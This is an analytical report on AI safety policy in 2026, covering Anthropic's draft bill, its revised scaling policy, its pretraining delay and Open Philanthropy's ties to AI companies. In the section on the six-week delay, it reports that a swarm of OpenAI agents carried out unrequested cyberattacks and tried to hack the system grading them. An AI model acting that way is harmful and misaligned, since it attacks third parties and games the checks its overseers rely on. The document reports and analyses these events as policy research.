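On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The company said the draft represented its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June. The framework was written for the public and the draft for legislators, and they differ enough to be worth comparing. The details of the draft below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), and the details of the framework come from Anthropic (2026).

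| Issue | Public framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Explore licensing; agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Government or pooled industry money suggested | The developer may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Updating the rules | An agency could issue rules, within limits | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
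| Blocking a model | Several options, including one that requires a lawsuit | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Override them only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures | Override state laws on frontier AI |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had helped shape SB 1047, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

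Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluations and override some state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would set standards for the evaluators. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expected that without such standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned about the same problem in its framework, calling it "evaluator shopping", and the draft left out the remedies Anthropic had suggested.

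Hashim credited the draft for its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. The draft would also require the independent evaluations that California had dropped from SB 53, and create a power, absent from both state laws, to block models. Its main weakness is that states could no longer pass stronger laws on the subject and no federal agency could tighten the rules, so every improvement would need another act of Congress.

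Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He described the draft as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices and said it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill.

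The June directive is another explanation for the draft. Anthropic had lost its best models overnight, on evidence it considered trivial, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim agreed, and saw the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. This explains the court's role well, but not why evaluators should certify themselves, which would not have protected Anthropic in June.

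The draft is therefore the best evidence that the weak-rules critique applies even to the developer most willing to support regulation. It is poor evidence for Sacks's version of the critique, because the June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

### Have open models fallen behind?

If safety rules had entrenched the leading closed developers, open-weight models should have fallen further behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven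 months in cybersecurity.

These gaps are too small to support the claim that regulation has destroyed open competition, but they prove little else. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and European fines for four months, and New York's law had not taken effect. Nobody knows how large the gaps would have been without these laws. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to their best models is wider.

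The comparison is also a poor measure of how small companies are doing. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, and the best open models come from Chinese developers who are mostly not subject to American state law. If these developers were burdened less than their American competitors, the rules might have moved open development abroad without widening the overall gap. The American lag is twice the Chinese one, which is consistent with this, but differences in strategy could explain it equally well, since American companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

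Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to restrict open weights, even if it wanted to. A better test of entrenchment would track the number of new companies training advanced models, their funding and their stated reasons for stopping, before and after each law took effect.

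### Why compute thresholds are losing their grip

In December, it became less certain which models these laws even cover. On the 4th, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

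If Kaplan's figures count training the way the California and New York laws do, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not legally frontier models. The laws would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but SB 53's duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents apply only to frontier models. For the others, Anthropic's safety reports would be voluntary, as they were in 2023.

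The law firm Orrick had predicted the opposite problem in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expecting cheaper computing and more investment to push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law. Both problems can occur at once, because a company with a lot of cheap hardware may cross the threshold with a mediocre model while a company with better algorithms builds a dangerous one that stays below it.

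The threshold will also become less useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The two-year figure is below even the European threshold, although European officials can also designate models below it.

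A lower threshold would catch these models, but on its own it would revive concerns about burdening small developers. In its June framework, Anthropic combines a threshold of 10^25 operations with the tests for revenue or research spending, and acknowledges that a capability threshold might eventually be needed. This combination would cover the leading companies' efficient models, as well as rich companies with no sales, without burdening startups. It would still miss a dangerous model from a small developer. Newsom made that objection to SB 1047, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that such models may need another law.

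California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can only recommend changes, because when legislators narrowed the bill, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage. The threshold therefore stays at 10^26 unless legislators vote to change it.

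## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy on 24 February 2026 and withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Critics had doubted from the start that this promise would hold under pressure. Less than nine months after withdrawing it, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the thresholds at which the old policy would have been hardest to follow.

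### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old if-then commitments with two lists: what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends the second, stricter list to the industry but won't commit to following it alone.

The lists differ more for some dangers than for others. They nearly match on the danger that a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, because Anthropic already has its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

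Anthropic recommends that the industry apply roughly Security Level 4, on a scale devised by the research organization RAND, to any model that could help a team of experts create a weapon far more damaging than Covid-19. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes this level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply its ASL-3 protections to more uses of such a model and to advise governments on detecting these threats early.

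| | Earlier versions, 2023–2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic may relax its safeguards in certain cases | Anthropic promises only its own plan |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | A commitment | Still a commitment |
| Security against state-level theft | A commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
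| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

The main addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its public models, and from internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If its case for going ahead depends on other companies' models being dangerous too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals in areas such as security and alignment, and Anthropic grades itself on them.

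Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay "highly capable" models in two cases. It defines these models as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all its competitors can make that argument for their models and it cannot yet do so for its own. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless.

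### How the escape clause grew

The earlier versions also let Anthropic set safeguards aside, and the grounds for doing so widened over time. The exception in Anthropic's first policy was narrower than the clause METR had suggested. According to Williams and Freund, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

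The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might relax its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act.

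Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy started from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if its rivals were careless. Anthropic never needed to invoke that clause, because it rewrote the policy before the situation arose. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The company had already loosened other promises and recorded the changes in the policy's change log. In October 2024 it dropped its sixfold safety margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet say how large the margin should be. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger had cited that promise in 2023 as evidence that the policy would eventually contain conditions for halting.

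On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. It argued that the risk came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That argument may well be right, but the timing illustrates a weakness of self-written standards, because the company narrowed a requirement in the month it had to meet it.

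### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and began pushing for a new version the following month. On the day it came out, he defended it at length, speaking for himself, not the company. One reader complained that hardly anyone in the discussion had mentioned his financial interest in Anthropic.

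Karnofsky said he had three goals in 2023. He wanted to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, since falling short of a published standard would embarrass them. He also wanted to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about which dangers were real and what would reduce them. He denied that a voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, had ever been a core goal. He said a few companies far ahead of the rest might conceivably slow down, but the plan did not depend on it.

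His earlier writings mostly support his denial, since they treated conditional pauses as a route to regulation and allowed for escape clauses. The denial fits Anthropic's policy less well, because the first version contained a plain commitment to pause, and readers had no way of knowing that someone who helped develop the idea did not much expect a pause to happen.

Karnofsky was most positive about resistance to jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a model's refusals. The policy required Anthropic to prevent users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and researchers prioritized the classifiers largely for that reason. Other teams had to run the classifiers in Anthropic's products, keep the cost down, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure that partner companies used the classifiers too. He thought the company would not have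 managed this without something like the policy, though he was unsure whether it deserved so much effort.

The results on security were more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few impressive measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a very large model. Karnofsky worried that they had neglected duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. People at the company also disagreed about whether the standard required them to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

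These are one insider's impressions, but they support a modest version of the case for standards. The policy worked best when the target was difficult but achievable. Karnofsky compared this to running, where aiming for a personal best makes a runner faster than aiming for a world record. The next targets were less achievable. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar.

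### The grey zone

The 2023 design was based on the assumption that tests would show fairly clearly when a model was dangerous, and that a company could then use the results to persuade governments and competitors. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single clear threshold. A company may spend years in a wide "grey zone" where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

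His example is biology, where Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0, and added that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies produce results.

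At ASL-3, Anthropic could assume the worst about a model's risks because the required safeguards were a reasonable burden. At the next level, the same caution would have required a pause, based on evidence that might not convince anyone else. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused under those conditions would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he didn't want to commit Anthropic to one in advance.

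Karnofsky's case for the change depends on the premise that competitors would not wait. The grey zone is not enough by itself, because critics had argued in 2023 that developers should have to show that a model is safe, and under that rule a model in the grey zone should wait. Karnofsky thought some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he did not consider the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer to slow down if the others did.

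He also disclosed that the old rules had put pressure on the people assessing risk, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. This disclosure by the strategy's leading advocate is still the best inside evidence for the critics' complaint about companies judging the risks of their own models.

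Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for finding a high risk, so that assessors could report it honestly. As a result, such a finding no longer triggers any particular response. An outside assessor would have eased the pressure to understate risk while keeping the consequence. But under version 3.0, Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Karnofsky said that few organizations had both the expertise and the independence to do such reviews, and that Anthropic was already trying out reviews it did not yet have to commission.

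### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it did so openly, without first violating the existing rules. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that the change was "any kind of U-turn". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Kaplan but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on.

Much of the evidence comes from employees' earlier statements. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read it, and quoted the sentence beginning "we commit to pause the scaling". Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its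 models from state-backed hackers.

Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had only said the policy made its conditions clear, not that the conditions would never change. This is a fair reading of one exchange, but a weak defense of the policy. Outsiders can't rely on a condition, however clearly written, if the company can remove it as soon as it becomes expensive. Another LessWrong commenter, aysja, made a similar point about Anthropic's claim that the policy was always a "living document". People had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure.

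Karnofsky was surprised that critics offered so few specifics about who had promised what to whom, or who had made important decisions based on those promises. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, preferred the new policy but conceded that the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment that deserved criticism, and accepted a share of the blame.

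Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that the company was right to abandon it. He still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promise. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as a weaker commitment than other employees did.

On balance, the critics are right about the impression Anthropic gave. The company did not breach a rule that was in force, but it benefited for more than two years from people's belief that the rule would hold. The harm also matches the one predicted in the legitimation critique. A promise to stop later made it easier to accept scaling now, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could constrain the company.

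### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund, giving their own views rather than GovAI's, disliked the new policy at first but then warmed to it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency.

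They credited Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and promising a significant effort to match any better safeguards a competitor had, if it could adopt them at similar cost. They also valued the reports on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release. No other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act, but a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release probably would not. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing more in return. Chris Painter of METR feared that without clear thresholds the danger might rise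 gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

Williams and Freund also argued that if one company can't solve the problem alone, as Anthropic reasoned, it should push hard for laws that bind all AI companies. They thought Anthropic's efforts fell short, and the weak draft bill it circulated in October supports their criticism. I.M.J. McInnis, a LessWrong commenter, went further and argued that companies are partly responsible for creating political will. In McInnis's view, if incentives were forcing Anthropic to give up things that protect human survival, it should have said so loudly and called a pause possible and desirable.

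This objection points to the weakest part of Anthropic's explanation. The company listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change, as if that climate were outside its influence. One company can't create a majority for regulation, but legislators pay attention to what the leading developers call feasible. Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed an indefinite or fixed-term pause as early as 2023.

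### Should advocates have sought direct limits?

Habryka also thought the collapse of Anthropic's pause commitment showed that most people worried about AI had chosen a bad strategy in 2023. In his account, they could have told policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and asked for measures to slow it immediately. Most chose instead to develop tests and company commitments first and turn them into law later.

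He was not saying that a sudden global pause had been achievable in 2023. His examples of direct limits were legal liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, extensive audits and moratoriums on new data centers. He thought such measures had attracted more support than if-then rules. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to more liability, and Senator Bernie Sanders and others were calling for data center moratoriums, but he had never seen a workable proposal for a law that tied requirements to capability evaluation results. He thought advocates should have spent more time explaining the risk of extinction to policymakers. In his experience, policymakers who took the subject seriously generally concluded that they had to prevent superintelligence.

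Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes. This undermined some of the original case for scaling policies, but he thought it counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen essentially no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. Legislators had used compute thresholds only to decide who must report, but SB 53 and the European code both contained elements of company scaling policies. He added that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original policy implied, because it would have cost researchers the chance to learn from more advanced models and avoided almost no risk.

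They also disagreed about what to compare. Habryka compared the effort behind scaling policies with the effort behind every kind of direct regulation. Karnofsky objected that this compared a narrow proposal with a very broad one. He argued that advocacy explicitly aimed at slowing AI had achieved nothing, and that regulation in general should be compared with the whole approach of testing models and requiring safeguards, which had influenced both companies and laws.

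Karnofsky has the better case if the strategies are judged by laws passed. But Habryka wanted to know how much a law slows AI, and by that measure both strategies had achieved close to nothing. Karnofsky himself wrote that no law had come close to requiring a pause or specific, ambitious safeguards. A commenter cited the European code as a counterexample, but it is a weak one because companies define acceptable risk for themselves under it.

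The laws are also a poor test of which strategy would have worked better with equal effort. Advocates worked hard on company policies, and legislators unsurprisingly adopted the ideas they had heard most about. SB 1047 failed because one governor vetoed it, which suggests that stronger measures had more support than Karnofsky thought, although the bill would not have limited the size of anyone's training run.

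### The research threshold and the stock market launch

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgment on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In February, Karnofsky had written that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing its higher thresholds within two years.

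The old policy had a similar threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. People at the company generally understood that reaching it would require protection against state-backed theft, which Karnofsky considered out of reach without something like a pause. If Anthropic had kept the old policy, it would probably have had to stop, invoke the escape clause, or argue that an expected acceleration did not yet count. Under version 3.0 it has no such general obligation. Even with its lead, Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model.

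Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety and prominent signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public. They said the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" and was "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day and that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

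The signatories came from camps that had opposed each other for years. They included Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants AI development halted; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics; and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster progress under the name Beff Jezos. They could agree because the statement combines the charges of legitimizing scaling and entrenching large companies but does not propose a remedy, and Soares and Verdon would want opposite remedies.

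The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but unfair in claiming it did so "quietly". The company announced the change, published its reasons and recorded what had changed. The charge of self-serving regulation fits the October draft bill better than the laws Anthropic had supported earlier. Many signatories are distinguished in other fields, so their signatures show how far distrust of the company had spread but add no evidence about its conduct.

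### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI to slow down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including an attempt to hack the system that graded them. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

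On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

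This resembles what the old policy had promised, since the company held back a model while it improved the safeguards. But Anthropic itself chose the occasion, the standard and the length of the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had identified this problem in September, when Anthropic made earlier temporary changes to its pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing from all the leading companies, not ad hoc decisions. The old policy's conditional pause had been an attempt to make pacing predictable.

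Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That is a reasonable description of how much ground Anthropic might lose to competitors, but the delay may do little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, in a response by Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimate comes from a model, not observation, but a small effect is plausible because competitors kept working and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

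Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Because this delay repeats, it could have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous model. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, but even the 60-day wait would add only about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened the new offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

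Amodei's position on a full stop had hardly changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the work could resume as slowly as possible without the United States falling behind.

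Other critics worried about entrenchment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A pace agreed among the leading companies could preserve their ranking. But the six-week delay is poor evidence of a wish to do so, because Anthropic gave its competitors time and got no promise in return.

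### The predictions of 2023

METR's forecast about adoption was accurate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and legislators later drew on them. METR had also hoped that experience and criticism would make the policies stronger. Anthropic's policy now requires more disclosure but fewer commitments, so it has become stronger on transparency but not on limits to scaling.

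Simeon Campos predicted the companies' behavior better than any of the defenders did. He expected companies to avoid ambitious promises unless governments required them, and to say that a pause was unrealistic or would help foreign rivals. Anthropic gave very similar reasons in February, as did Amodei in November. But Campos underestimated what companies would do voluntarily at moderate cost, since Anthropic built and kept its ASL-3 safeguards when no law required them.

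Habryka doubted that Anthropic's security commitments would ever stop it from scaling, at a time when prediction market traders put the chance of a forced pause of at least a month at 35%. By April 2026 that chance had fallen close to 0%, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The November delay lasted six weeks and was partly about security, but Amodei presented it as a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard. Habryka was right about the commitments, though they may have helped to create a company that was willing to delay.

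Hubinger was right that there would be further chances to legislate, since California and New York both passed laws in 2025. His larger prediction, that governments would turn strict scaling policies into compulsory pauses, has not come true so far. In 2026 he said that people should put less weight on this route because it had become extremely unlikely.

Karnofsky had expected governments to treat the companies' standard as a minimum wherever political support for going further was strong. The American laws mostly left the content of the frameworks to the companies, so the standard worked more like a maximum. His prediction is hard to refute, because he can say that the strong support never materialized. His critics had warned that company policies might weaken that support. The record doesn't show whether they did, because much else in American politics changed at the same time.

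Paul Christiano had predicted that clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. Biology tests stayed ambiguous, and the clearest sign Amodei cited was an incident in which agents attacked real targets without instructions. Christiano was partly right, but the warning did not come from the kind of threshold companies had built their policies around.

Soares had expected that the problems uncovered by tests would be hard to fix. Anthropic couldn't see a way to make its security withstand attacks by states, which supports him on that point. It doesn't establish his stronger claim that careful observers would come to see current methods as unsafe for much smarter AI, since Amodei and Karnofsky still disagree with him.

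Christiano, however, has moved toward Soares's conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano said an AI takeover might be possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Connor Leahy and his co-author had wanted him to make a public statement like this in 2023. He made it three years later, without the coordinated campaign they had asked for, so their prediction that honest opposition would buy more time than scaling policies remains untested.

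## What funders said and did, 2017–2026

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has paid for much of the work behind the standards-first strategy and has long had ties to the companies that the standards are supposed to restrain. It researched and recommended grants, and most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and announced that it wanted to help more donors find and fund good projects (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

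### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, although most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI.

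This was an early version of the bargain that critics of scaling policies later attacked, in which people worried about AI support a company building it in the hope of influencing how it does so. Open Philanthropy also hoped that involvement with a leading developer would give work on AI risk more legitimacy. Critics later complained that such involvement gave legitimacy to the developers instead.

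Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading developer would probably affect the outcome far more than a group that worked only on reducing risk. In October 2017 it recommended one eighth as much for MIRI, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

The grant page disclosed serious conflicts of interest: Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally no longer published such disclosures with its grants, and it removed most of the old ones from its website.

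People still disagree about what the grant did. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise its next round sooner. A skeptic asked whether OpenAI would still have lasted long enough, and done well enough, to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. The defender is clearly right about the founding, since OpenAI was more than a year old at the time of the grant. The skeptic's question is the better one, but nobody can answer it with much confidence.

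The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he began looking into safety standards in 2023, he said this conflict of interest might limit him to giving advice without formal powers. He added that employees of AI companies would also be advising on standards and had a more direct conflict than he did. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

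Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. This rules out personal profit but leaves a conflict of interest, because his foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, a transfer that would not change this incentive. The site is largely machine-made, so the figure needs better support.

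Coefficient Giving now bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, or on inside information. It still lets them join boards under certain conditions, but encourages them to consider serving as observers or just giving feedback instead. These rules discourage a repeat of Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board. However, they cover only the investments of staff, not those of the donor, who held the largest stake.

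### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in government.

The three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, although one fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

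Critics made three complaints. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder had policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who funded the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried about the fellows' advice, which she expected to draw lawmakers away from bias and privacy and toward a licensing system that only a few companies could satisfy. Her complaint combines the distraction argument with the entrenchment critique.

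Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even early on, when it managed the funding. Both pointed out that other groups also fund congressional fellows.

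In a 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that applicants did not need any particular worldview, so the document is poor evidence of a test of belief. But a program like this hardly needs such a test, because applicants know who pays for the fellowship, and many of them will have chosen it for that reason.

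Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's grant listing, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023, about 99% of what it lists for that year. The listing may miss some gifts, and the grant probably covers several years, since Horizon spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Even so, Horizon depended on Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, far more than its director's answers suggested.

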